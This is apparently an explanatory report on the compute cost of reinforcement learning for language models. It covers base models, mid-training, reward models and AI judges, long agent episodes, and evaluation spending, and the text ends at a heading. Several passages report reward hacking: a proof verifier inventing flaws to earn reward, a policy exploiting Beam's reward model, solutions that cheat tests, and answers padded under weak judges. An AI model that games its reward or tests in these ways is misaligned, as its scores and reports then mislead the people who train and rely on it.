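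The advantage reverses on easy problems, because a policy that succeeds nearly every time produces fewer useful groups. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng et al.) defines difficulty by how often the base model succeeds, so the same problem set can be hard for one model and easy for the next. A better base model needs fewer rollouts on tasks that were hard for its predecessor, but it also makes some of the older tasks useless for training.

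*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tests the relationship under equal reinforcement learning budgets. The experiments pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play and then applied GRPO on chess puzzles. Chess let the researchers control the pretraining data completely and check every move. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results fitted

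score = level + slope × log₁₀(reinforcement learning compute ÷ reference compute).

The level depended on pretraining loss. At the largest reference budget, the models' ranking by loss had a correlation of 0.99 with their ranking by score. The slope rose with the number of pretraining tokens, so models pretrained on more games also improved faster.

The formula gives the reinforcement learning compute saved by a better base model. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a better base model scores 5 points higher at equal compute. The better model then reaches any given score with 10^(5/10), or 3.2, times less reinforcement learning compute. A steeper slope can save more. Gaining 30 points takes 100 times the reference compute if each tenfold increase adds 15 points, but 32 times if it adds 20.

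The pattern also appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths, at 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. These runs mostly stopped before scores levelled off, so the formula can't predict how a better base model changes the maximum score.

More pretraining isn't always the most efficient way to reduce rollouts. In the chess experiments, the best split of a small budget put nearly everything into pretraining, but reinforcement learning's optimal share grew with the budget. The fitted optimal share rose from about 20% of operations at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. At the utilizations assumed earlier, 28% of operations would take roughly half the machine time.

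Sampling more often doesn't fully make up for a weak base model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares 5 and 64 rollouts per prompt on school maths, using easy problems to imitate late pretraining checkpoints and hard problems to imitate early ones. The model learned more from each prompt with 64 rollouts, but for most of training it learned more per unit of compute with 5, most clearly on the hard problems.

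### Mid-training

Developers can also prepare a base model for reinforcement learning with mid-training, a shorter stage of training on selected data. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) first applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to two base models with about 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 improved steadily, but Llama 3.2 barely improved and began to repeat itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit, so its rollouts used more compute and it learned less from them. After mid-training on 220 billion tokens, mostly maths text, the Llama models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

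The benefit often appeared only after reinforcement learning, not in ordinary tests of the mid-trained model. Measuring a pretraining gain at equal loss or equal benchmark score can therefore miss the property that reduces the number of rollouts needed.

The saving has to justify the machine time spent on mid-training. Each reinforcement learning step in these experiments used up to 2,048 rollouts of at most 4,096 tokens. A run of 500 steps would process at most 4.2 billion tokens, and at the assumed utilizations, mid-training on 220 billion tokens would take at least 14 times as much machine time. That is a lot of preparation for one run but reasonable for a model that many experiments will use.

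Some of the compute saved on rollouts also goes to inference elsewhere, such as generating training data. Wang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite web pages into a corpus of 73.8 billion tokens. Generating that much text takes about 1.0 × 10^22 operations, more than twice the 4 × 10^21 needed to mid-train a 3-billion-parameter model on 220 billion tokens. Other teams can reuse the corpus, which spreads that compute over more projects.

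*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with less mid-training. Across seven base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters from four families, mid-training on about 27 billion tokens followed by reinforcement learning raised the average over six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning left most of the base models near zero on competition maths. Changing the mid-training data moved the average by 3 to 6 points, while changing the mixture of reinforcement learning tasks moved it by less than 2.

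There is less evidence on agents. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one with mid-training on 100 billion tokens and one without, each trained with the same 20 GRPO steps. The mid-trained version scored 63.2% on SWE-bench Verified at the start, against 61.2% for the other, and was 2.6 points ahead at the end. The lead therefore lasted through the start of reinforcement learning, but neither version improved in so short a run, so the test can't show whether mid-training reduces the number of rollouts needed to reach a given score.

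Mid-training can also make a strong model worse. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that a supervised version lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B. Adding reinforcement learning to the mid-training stage brought the average to 36.6%, slightly above the original 35.7%. With Llama3-8B, more mid-training of this kind generally led to higher rewards later. But this method generates its own rollouts, so part of the rollout cost only moves to an earlier stage.

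### Smaller models trained for longer

Roberts and colleagues tested the idea behind the third row of the table of uses by comparing 106 models of 5 to 901 million parameters at equal pretraining budgets and equal sampling budgets, so smaller models got more attempts. At the largest training budget, the best model for predicting the last word of a passage had 37 million parameters and was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 recommended by the usual Chinchilla rule. It succeeded at least once in 27 attempts on 49.9% of passages. The Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million parameters and two attempts, succeeded on 27.3%. Small, heavily trained models performed best on all eight tasks.

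The advantage shrank but persisted after fine-tuning. On science questions, an 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for the best Chinchilla-style model. Heavily trained models are harder to fine-tune, which may also matter for reinforcement learning, though these experiments didn't include any. The experiments treated a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, whereas a useful policy has to succeed reliably. They also counted each attempt as one token, which leaves out the extra compute that long answers need.

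A smaller policy can train on more rollouts for the same money, but this saves nothing if it learns proportionally less from each token. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, ran GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at matched operation counts. A token from the largest model takes about 4.7 times as much compute as one from the smallest, so the same budget allows far fewer rollouts and updates. The best size varied with the budget, the kind of reward and the test. The runs used few random seeds and trained only small add-on weights. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* also finds a trade-off between model size and number of training steps at fixed compute.

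### Whether the savings last

The best argument that pretraining gains also lower rollout cost is that developers already choose their models with rollouts in mind. Dwarkesh Podcast states that frontier developers train models on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to save on inference in reinforcement learning and deployment. The savings from a smaller model and from fewer rollouts can also multiply. If a tenfold gain goes into the smaller, longer-trained model and better data halves the number of rollouts, the evenly split experiment becomes 9.9 times cheaper, almost the full gain.

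Measurements of inference cost are consistent with this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the cost of running models at a given performance falls about threefold a year. Under the square-root rule, Epoch AI's estimate that pretraining efficiency improves 2.8 times a year would imply only a 1.7-fold yearly fall in inference cost, so other improvements must contribute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the inference gain to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Distillation lowers the cost of repeating last year's experiment on a small model, but it helps much less with an experiment on the largest model, which has no better model to learn from.

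However, developers tend to spend the savings on longer reasoning. If tokens become 3.2 times cheaper but answers become four times longer, rollouts cost 26% more than before, and the evenly split experiment is only 1.5 times cheaper despite the tenfold pretraining gain. Including the cost of reading the cache would raise the total further. R1-Zero's answers grew 18-fold during training, so a fourfold increase is modest.

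Better base models can encourage this lengthening. Runwal and colleagues found that mid-training produced longer chains of reasoning. Wang and colleagues got their better results from data with long worked solutions, but those runs needed a token limit of 8,192 instead of 4,096 and had sudden jumps in length and drops in score. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute but made inference substantially more expensive. This move counts as an efficiency gain by the usual definition, even though it raises the cost of every rollout.

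The evidence suggests that pretraining efficiency gains produce a partial saving in rollout cost when the task and answer length are fixed. Developers rarely hold either fixed, perhaps because, as the chess results suggest, the best use of a larger effective budget gives reinforcement learning a larger share. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

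## What reward models, verifiers and AI judges add

The calculations so far left out the compute needed to score rollouts, which is close to zero for maths problems with a known answer. But developers now also apply reinforcement learning to medical advice, legal analysis and written proofs, where the scorer is often another language model. Scoring a rollout can then take more GPU time than generating it.

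### Types of scorer

The cheapest scorer is an ordinary program running on CPUs. It can compare an answer with a stored one almost instantly. Unit tests for code take longer, and in the RollPacker timings they took a larger share of the step than a 7-billion-parameter AI judge did.

A reward model is a neural network trained to score rollouts. The simplest kind processes the finished rollout in one forward pass and outputs a number. It generates no text, so it avoids the slow decode phase.

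An AI judge, also called a generative reward model, usually writes some reasoning before its verdict. The cost multiplies if a team uses several judges or has the judge separately assess each criterion in a rubric (a list of criteria for one task).

A verifier can also be an agent, which might open the code, run it and look for evidence over many turns. Scoring then becomes a second episode, with its own growing context and waits for tools.

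The table shows the estimated GPU time for scoring one 10,000-token rollout. The scorer is as large as the policy, and utilization is 5% for decoding and 40% for everything else, as before. Generating a token therefore takes eight times as much GPU time as reading one. Generating the rollout counts as 100 units, and the weight update takes 37.5.

| Scorer | Tokens read | Tokens written | Scoring time | Scoring's share of the step |
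|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check or unit test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Reward model, one pass | 10,000 | 0 | 12.5 | 8% |
| One judge with written reasoning | 10,000 | 2,000 | 32.5 | 19% |
| Five rubric items, shared cache | 10,000 | 10,000 | 112.5 | 45% |
| Five rubric items, separate reading | 50,000 | 10,000 | 162.5 | 54% |
| Agent with tools | 40,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 42% |

If an AI judge writes 2,000 tokens for each of five rubric items, judging takes as much decoding as the rollout. Reading the rollout adds 12.5 units if the engine caches it once for all five items, and 62.5 if it reads the rollout again for each item. With the shared cache, judging raises inference's share of the step from 73% to 85%.

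The delay can be much shorter than the total machine time because a team with enough GPUs can assess the five items in parallel, and each assessment is only a fifth as long as the rollout. A judge with a tenth of the policy's active parameters would cut the rubric's compute to about 11 units, while one with ten times as many would raise it to 1,125.

### Why one paper calls scoring time negligible

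In their November 2025 paper on SpecActor, Cheng and colleagues call scoring time negligible because reward models only compute a forward pass. Scoring and weight updates together took only about 5% of the time in their breakdown, so the forward pass can't have taken long. Other scorers can take longer, and the September 2026 survey by Gholipour and colleagues warns that verifiers, sandboxed tests and judge models can all delay a training step. If Cheng's team switched to a judge that wrote 2,000 tokens on each of five criteria, scoring time would no longer be negligible.

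Measured overheads vary widely. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 steps, or about 0.07 seconds per step. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that a learned critic added about a quarter to training time, and one that needed only a prefill pass added about a tenth. A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, found that generative reward models can be about five times slower than scalar ones, even in relatively controlled comparisons.

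The policy's own rollouts can take up a small share of a training step. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small policy learned to suggest concepts that would help a larger, frozen model solve a problem. Scoring eight sets of suggestions required 1,024 answers from the larger model and 1,024 judge calls. A typical step took 413 seconds, of which the policy's suggestions took 18, the larger model's answers about 300, judging about 85, and the weight update about 10. Scoring, including the larger model's answers, took 93% of the step, and judging alone took 21%.

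### What rubric judges cost in practice

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of grading answers to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Each conversation in their sample had an average of 11.6 criteria. The two most expensive judges assessed one criterion per call at a medium reasoning setting, while the others assessed up to three per call at a low setting. The last column multiplies the cost per answer by the 96,000 rollouts in one of their training runs.

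| Judge | Calls per answer | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 19,991 | 1,330 | $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 16,022 | 1,071 | $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,423 | 75 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,423 | 91 | $43 |
| GPT oss 20B | 4.3 | 5,522 | 635 | $8 |

Most of the cost difference comes from token prices. Opus used 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much. The Gemma judges also generated fewer than ten tokens per criterion, so their work was nearly all prefill. A rubric becomes as expensive as the rollout only when the judge reasons at length about each item.

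Grading with Gemma 4 26B on the team's own machines took 0.51 H100-seconds per rollout, or about 14 H100-hours for the run. That would be 37% of the total if training took about 24 GPU-hours, the paper's figure for a run with an 8-billion-parameter policy. But the whole project logged 11,300 GPU-hours of training for fewer than 50 completed runs. At that average per completed run, which includes time spent on failed and repeated runs, grading would be about 5%.

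A judge can also be expensive because its GPUs sit idle. *RollArt* (2025) describes a software engineering run with 28 GPUs for rollouts and four for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model's GPUs averaged 7.4% utilization, so an eighth of the run's GPUs did work that would have filled about a third of one GPU. The paper recommends serverless scoring, in which a shared pool supplies GPUs only when rollouts need scores.

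Reflection AI runs Beam's judge separately from the policy and can change the judge's capacity without changing the trainer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the judge as a fixed model that reviews solutions on tasks where the team has enabled it, but gives no GPU count or cost for it. Some of Beam's other training used much longer rubrics than the worked example, with about 21.8 items per prompt. At 2,000 tokens per item, a judge would write 43,600 tokens for one score, or far fewer if it gave only brief verdicts.

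### What better scoring buys

Plesner and colleagues found that an expensive judge often isn't necessary. They trained policies with up to 12 judges and had three frontier models grade the results. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B finished an average of 1.0 percentage point behind those trained with the best judge and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Choosing the cheapest judge that agreed with a frontier model on at least 80% of criteria worked less well. The resulting policies finished an average of 2.7 points behind, and on the full HealthBench mixture they achieved only 46% of the available improvement.

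Training with very weak judges made policies worse. One judge agreed with the frontier models on only about half of the criteria. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with it fell from 0.08 to 0.03 on the hard questions, and its answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one. But agreement didn't reliably predict how useful a judge was for training. Qwen3 8B agreed on 77% of criteria, yet an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored 0.08, half its score before training.

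Plesner and colleagues never trained a policy with any of the three frontier judges, so their results can't show whether the best judges are worth their price. They also didn't repeat runs in a controlled way, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

Extra scoring has a clearer purpose for proofs, since a single reading may miss a subtle mistake. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so the team added a meta-verifier that checks whether the listed problems are real. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of the scores.

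This design requires a lot of scoring. Each rollout contains a proof and the policy's own assessment of it. The verifier scores the proof, and that score makes up 76% of the main reward. A second check grades the self-assessment, so each rollout needs at least two written analyses. To label new proofs for training the verifier, the team generated many analyses per proof, had the meta-verifier check those that reported problems, and accepted a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of them. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

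Repeated analyses catch more flaws in a proof, but the flaws they report need checking. If each analysis has a 5% chance of finding a subtle flaw, and the analyses are independent, eight of them will all miss it 66% of the time, and 64 will all miss it 4% of the time. If each analysis also has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, a correct proof passes all 64 only 4% of the time. Without meta-verification to check the reported flaws, 64 analyses would lead to the rejection of nearly every proof, including correct ones.

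Shao and colleagues used 64 verification analyses per proof when they tested the finished model on its hardest problems. They started with 64 proofs, which required 4,096 analyses before any revision. Each later round could produce 512 revised proofs, and checking each one 64 times would take another 32,768 analyses. With this search, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition. The search also generated many more proofs, so the score doesn't isolate what the extra verification contributed.

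Better scoring can also stop a policy from exploiting its judge. In Beam's training on open-ended conversation, scores under the first recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. With stronger judges and better comparison answers, scores plateaued instead of collapsing, and they kept rising only after the team fixed specific exploits. The fixes included two more graders, one for unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and one for withheld content. Reflection AI also collected new human ratings every two weeks to keep the judges aligned with human preferences. Several things changed between recipes, so a larger judge alone may not have been enough.

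The form of the score can matter as much as the compute behind it. Beam's judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer, because when answers were scored separately, the scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge gave an average score of 0.990 out of 1, which left almost no differences in score for GRPO to use. A reward model trained on good and deliberately damaged reasoning worked better. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from rankings and reports that an ordinary judge couldn't match them just by using more compute.

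Poor scoring can also make rollouts more expensive by encouraging longer answers. In the legal and financial runs by Plesner and colleagues, average answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. This happened with every judge they tried, and they couldn't tell useful detail from padding. Reflection AI's reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the company subtracted a penalty for length.

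### Spending less on scoring

A judge's weights usually stay fixed during training, so a team can compress the judge or fit a draft model to it once, without the repeated updates that a changing policy requires. The team can also use a much smaller judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attached a linear classifier, or probe, to a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model. The probe predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer meets a criterion, so the model doesn't have to write a verdict. On science questions, the probe's agreement with GPT-4o's labels was 0.835 macro-F1 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.443 when the same model wrote its verdicts.

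The probe raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643 when used as the reward for GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The probe first needs labelled examples, in this case about 15,000 from GPT-4o.

*PAIR* (2026) applies probes to activations that the system has already computed and stored. Scoring one step of an agent's rollout takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so the 20,000 scores in a small training run take a few seconds, compared with about 2.8 GPU-hours for an AI judge. At the same rates, the 770,000 scores in a larger run would take under three minutes with the probes and about 108 GPU-hours with the judge. *AgentTune* (2026) likewise keeps its AI judge mainly for final evaluations and offers a small text classifier for use during training, because judging every rollout adds a lot of delay for little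 extra signal.

Putting several criteria into one judge call avoids rereading the same text for each criterion, but *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that this generally made judgments worse and less useful for training. The loss may be small for a strong judge. In tests by Plesner and colleagues, Opus agreed with its own more careful verdicts 95.5% of the time even when it judged three criteria per call with less reasoning.

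Beam reduces judge calls by sending its judge only the rollouts that pass the automated checks. If 40% of rollouts pass, the judge has 60% fewer to review. It can veto a pass, which catches solutions that cheat the tests, but it can't approve a good solution that the tests wrongly rejected. Reflection AI can configure the system to count a rollout as failed if the judge doesn't respond after several retries, so an outage can waste finished rollouts.

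A judge can also stop early on all-or-nothing rubrics, which Beam used for instruction following, because one failed item determines the score. If a rubric has 22 items and an answer independently meets each with 90% probability, a judge that stops at the first failure checks nine on average. But it has to check the items one at a time, which takes longer than checking them all at once.

Overlapping scoring with other work reduces the time it adds to training, but not the amount of scoring. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) returns each agent's reward as soon as its rollout ends, while the other agents continue. RRC sends its judge calls in parallel and overlaps them with policy updates, which kept training time almost the same as the baseline's. In tests by Gao and colleagues, RollPacker's faster scoring, which relies partly on overlap, made training 23.9% faster on average.

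A slow judge can still delay the last rollout in a synchronous step. In asynchronous training, it leaves finished rollouts waiting while the policy continues to update. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write proofs of up to 50,000 tokens, notes that judge delay matters even more in asynchronous systems because it slows both generation and training. The team chose GPT-OSS-20B as its judge partly because it was faster than the larger alternative.

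## How longer tasks raise the cost of a training episode

An episode is a rollout in which an agent works over many turns, usually calling a tool in each one. Doubling the number of turns can more than double the cost, because the model's context in each turn includes the history of earlier turns. Longer episodes also fail more often, so a team may have to run many of them before one provides a useful training signal.

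### What one episode uses

An episode has five kinds of cost:

- **Written tokens.** The model decodes its reasoning and its tool calls.
- **Read tokens.** The engine prefills the task, the tools' output and any history that has dropped out of the cache.
- **Memory.** The KV cache takes up GPU memory for as long as the engine keeps it, including while a tool runs.
- **Sandbox machines.** Each episode needs its own environment from start to finish, usually on CPUs.
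- **Elapsed time.** The turns run one after another, so every wait for the model or a tool adds to the total.

Sandboxes alone can require a large computing system. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training needed millions of them at once. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each attempt at one set of coding tasks 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory. With the same allocation, the 110,000 rollouts in progress on Beam's system would need 220,000 CPUs and 880 TB of memory.

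### An episode of 200 turns

Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 200 and a tool returns 800. Without a cache, the engine processes 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second and so on, for a total of

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens.

With perfect cache reuse, the model processes each token in the episode once, for a total of 200,000 tokens instead of 20.1 million. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 40% utilization, this reduces the H100 time from about two hours to just over a minute, not counting attention.

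Real systems fall in between. Beam's cache coverage is over 94%, while perfect reuse in this example would mean 99%. At 94%, the engine would process 1.2 million tokens, six times the minimum. Recomputing the history after weight updates could cause a gap of that size, since eleven updates spread evenly over the episode would add 1.1 million tokens.

Even with caching, attention takes more computation as an episode gets longer, because the model still compares each new token with all the earlier ones. That takes about 20 billion comparisons over 200 turns and 80 billion over 400. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, attention over the 200 turns would take nearly twice as much arithmetic as multiplying by the weights.

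The time spent reading the cache from memory grows in the same way. At 320 KiB per token, the cache reaches 61 GiB by the last turn, which is most of an H100's memory. Reading it once for each of the 40,000 tokens the model writes takes about 6.5 minutes of H100 time in total. For an episode with 400 turns, the total is 26 minutes. Both times are shorter for models with smaller caches.

For comparison with this example, the table gives Liu and colleagues' totals for several models on real tasks, averaged over four attempts per task. DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro contain long software engineering tasks, while Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks. The token counts include input and output.

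| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 31 | 0.9 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSWE | 53 | 3.1 million |
| Kimi K3 | DeepSWE | 115 | 10.2 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 123 | 9.4 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSWE | 136 | 16.6 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSWE | 142 | 19.2 million |

Qwen3.8-27B made 4.6 times as many tool calls on DeepSWE as on Terminal-Bench and used 21 times as many tokens, which is almost exactly 4.6 squared. The match is this close partly by luck, because the amount of text per call also differs between tasks.

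### Memory during tool calls

While a tool runs, the episode's cache sits idle on the GPU. The engine can either keep the cache in GPU memory for the next turn or free the space for other episodes (*Idleness is Relative*, 2026).

Whether an engine should keep the cache or rebuild it depends on how long the tool takes. Near the end of the 200-turn example, the cache fills about 82% of one H100's memory, and rebuilding it would take about three and a half minutes of H100 time, including attention. If memory limits the number of rollouts, holding the cache for about four minutes uses as much H100 time as rebuilding it. An engine should therefore keep the cache during a test that takes seconds and drop it during a job that takes an hour.

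Ordinary engines may evict an agent's cache at every tool call, according to *Continuum* (2025). The agent then has to rejoin the queue, and the engine has to read the history again. Moving the cache to CPU memory avoids the second reading but not the queue. *Continuum* instead keeps each cache for a limited time. *SAGA* (2026) bases the time limit on how long each type of tool usually takes. By default, the limit is long enough to cover 95% of calls, and *SAGA* shortens it once memory use passes 70%. Beam's system reserves each rollout's place during a tool call, then returns the rollout to the same GPU.

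Trimming the history reduces memory use and attention computation. If the agent in the example replaced its history with a 2,000-token summary whenever the history reached 50,000 tokens, it would write four summaries. The average context would fall from 100,000 tokens to about 25,000, and the largest cache from 61 GiB to 15 GiB.

A summary can leave out something the agent needs later. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes summarizing part of the rollout, so the final score trains the summaries along with the other actions. In its tests, the best summarizer raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 55.5%. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) splits the work into up to ten branches, each with its own context. The agent can use 327,680 tokens in total, but the model never handles more than 32,768 at once.

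### At most 12 updates a day

Adding machines lets more episodes run at once, but the turns within each episode still have to run in sequence. If the longest episode in each batch of a synchronous run takes two hours, the run can make at most 12 updates a day, and slightly fewer once scoring and the updates themselves are included. A run of 500 updates would therefore take at least six weeks. Extra machines would allow larger batches, which may improve each update, but they wouldn't raise the daily limit on updates.

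Asynchronous training removes this limit, but each episode still takes as long and uses as much machine time. If an update changes how the policy starts a two-hour task, the first evidence of whether it helped arrives two hours later. This allows at most 12 successive rounds per day of trying a change and learning from the result.

Grouping rollouts adds another delay. In Beam's asynchronous run, the largest source of staleness was the difference in policy versions between rollouts in the same group. The single-rollout method from Hou and colleagues avoids this delay.

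*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) points out that many training frameworks assume every interaction with the environment takes the same time. A method that discounts later rewards by the number of turns treats a one-second file search and an hour-long job as equal delays.

### One result for the whole episode

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance on each turn of making a mistake it can't recover from. An episode of 200 turns then succeeds 13% of the time, and one of 400 turns succeeds 1.8% of the time. With groups of eight episodes, the share of useful groups, those with both successes and failures, drops from 68% to 13%. Each episode also costs at least twice as much, so the cost per useful group rises at least tenfold. Agents can recover from many mistakes, which would make the real increase smaller.

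Each success takes the most compute at the start of training, when the policy rarely succeeds. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes five minutes of GPU time, about the average for Beam, each success takes about 83 GPU-hours. Even when an attempt succeeds, the score doesn't show which of its hundreds of actions mattered.

Ord makes a broader version of this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, each token can teach the model up to about 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 bits later. A pass-or-fail episode provides at most one bit. Reasoning models of o1's generation probably wrote more than 10,000 tokens per episode, so they learned less than 0.0001 bits per token.

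For longer tasks, Ord uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output. Training on such tasks would then provide less than one bit per million output tokens, around a millionth of what pretraining provides. An episode yields a full bit on average only when the model succeeds half the time, and at a 1% success rate it yields 0.08 bits.

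Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that one bit of information about success may be more useful than one bit about the wording of a web comment. The second point seems important to me in weighing the estimate, because a pretrained model may already be able to do most of the steps and need only a little information to choose between them.

### Getting more from each episode

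Partial credit gives the trainer more than one bit per episode. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to build machine learning models. They set several score thresholds for each task, based on how well simple and more advanced methods perform, so an agent that beats only the simple method still earns some credit. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such scores.

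Process rewards score individual actions. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards a coding agent for opening relevant files and making failing tests pass, and penalizes it for breaking tests that had passed. Each reward is the change in a running progress score, so the agent can't gain reward by breaking something and then repairing it. A second sandbox repeats the agent's edits and runs the tests while the agent continues working. Over 9,600 training episodes, this took about 36 seconds of sandbox time per episode but added 2.07 seconds of delay.

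The trained policy solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% after ordinary GRPO. It averaged 82 turns per task, compared with 114 after GRPO and 80 before training. *SWE-Master* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning lengthened episodes, with many using 120 to 140 turns. Better feedback can improve learning and keep episodes shorter, but process rewards of this kind need a set of tests and a list of relevant files, which many long tasks lack.

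Another remedy is to start partway through a failed attempt. SPROUT saves the sandbox's disk and the conversation after every turn. For each task, it runs two episodes from the beginning and continues each three times from a saved turn. If both original episodes fail, the model uses the test results to diagnose the failure and choose where to resume and what to do next. The trainer leaves the diagnosis out of the training text, so the policy learns to take the better step without it.

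With a 27-billion-parameter model on eight B300 GPUs, SPROUT cut the time per training step from 3.77 hours to 2.28. It scored 7.1 to 24.7 points higher than GRPO on three benchmarks, and GRPO had lowered the model's scores on two of them.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the detailed feedback. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of DeepSWE with the full method and 42.5% in a single attempt. It solved 49.6% when it resumed without a suggested next step, and 53.1% when the test results showed only pass or fail. Eight rounds with one continuation each solved 91.2% of tasks with 526 million tokens, while one round of eight continuations solved 76.1% with 745 million. However, saving tokens this way can take more time because the eight rounds have to run in sequence.

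Training on shorter tasks saves much of the time if the skills carry over. Running an agent's code on a standard machine learning task took nearly 200 seconds on average, so 20 runs would take over an hour. Zhou and colleagues generated artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples, which cut each run to under 15 seconds. Agents trained on them won 20% to 67% more medals on real competition tasks than agents trained only on demonstrations. Using less data works because large datasets cause most of the delay, but it wouldn't shorten a task that takes long because it needs hundreds of decisions.

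Beam provides some evidence that skills also carry over between subjects. Its score on BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 while its reinforcement learning included no search or browsing tasks. This counts against the strongest reading of Ord's further suggestion that reinforcement learning mainly produces narrow skills, but it doesn't show that training on short tasks prepares a model for much longer ones.

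Demonstrations help when early success rates are near zero, because the model can learn from every action in a successful example. Reflection AI began Beam's agent training by briefly training it to imitate successful attempts by an earlier version of the model. But someone or something has to complete the task first, and the medal results suggest that models can improve beyond what imitation alone achieves.

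### What agent-training runs report

Published accounts rarely give turns, tokens, tool time and machine time for the same run. The table combines reported averages with figures calculated from totals. The machine-time figures include weight updates.

| Training run | Turns per episode | Tokens written | Tool time | Generation or machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 47 | n/a | 50 seconds | 5.4 minutes generating |
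| *FC-SWE*, late in training | 62 | 16,200 | n/a | n/a |
| Liu and colleagues, GRPO | n/a | n/a | n/a | 7.1 B300-minutes |
| Beam | n/a | n/a | n/a | about 5 GB300-minutes |

*FC-SWE* (2026) trains a coding agent partly on recovering from failed attempts. In its main attempts, the agent wrote 9% fewer tokens than one trained with GRPO, and 5.2% of those attempts hit a limit, compared with 10.5% under GRPO. The recovery attempts use extra compute, so these figures don't establish that the whole run used less.

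Tools take a modest share of the time in the coding runs and in simulated environments. In *AutoForge* (2025), the simulated environment took 14% of the combined time for tools, generation and updates. But with real machine learning jobs, a single tool call may take longer than all of the model's text generation.

There is little evidence on episodes that last many hours. Liu and colleagues stopped DeepSWE attempts after three hours, and few of Beam's rollouts took more than one hour. Earlier machine learning agents had up to 24 hours per task, but most of that research improved the software around the model instead of training the model. At 24 hours per episode, a synchronous run could make only one update a day. None of these reports describes a run made up mainly of many-hour episodes, so their cost and the number needed for learning can only be extrapolated.

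## What agent evaluations cost

Several groups have published what they paid to evaluate agents. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks, at September 2025 prices. The average rollout used about 115,000 tokens and cost $1.84.

### The bill for one pass

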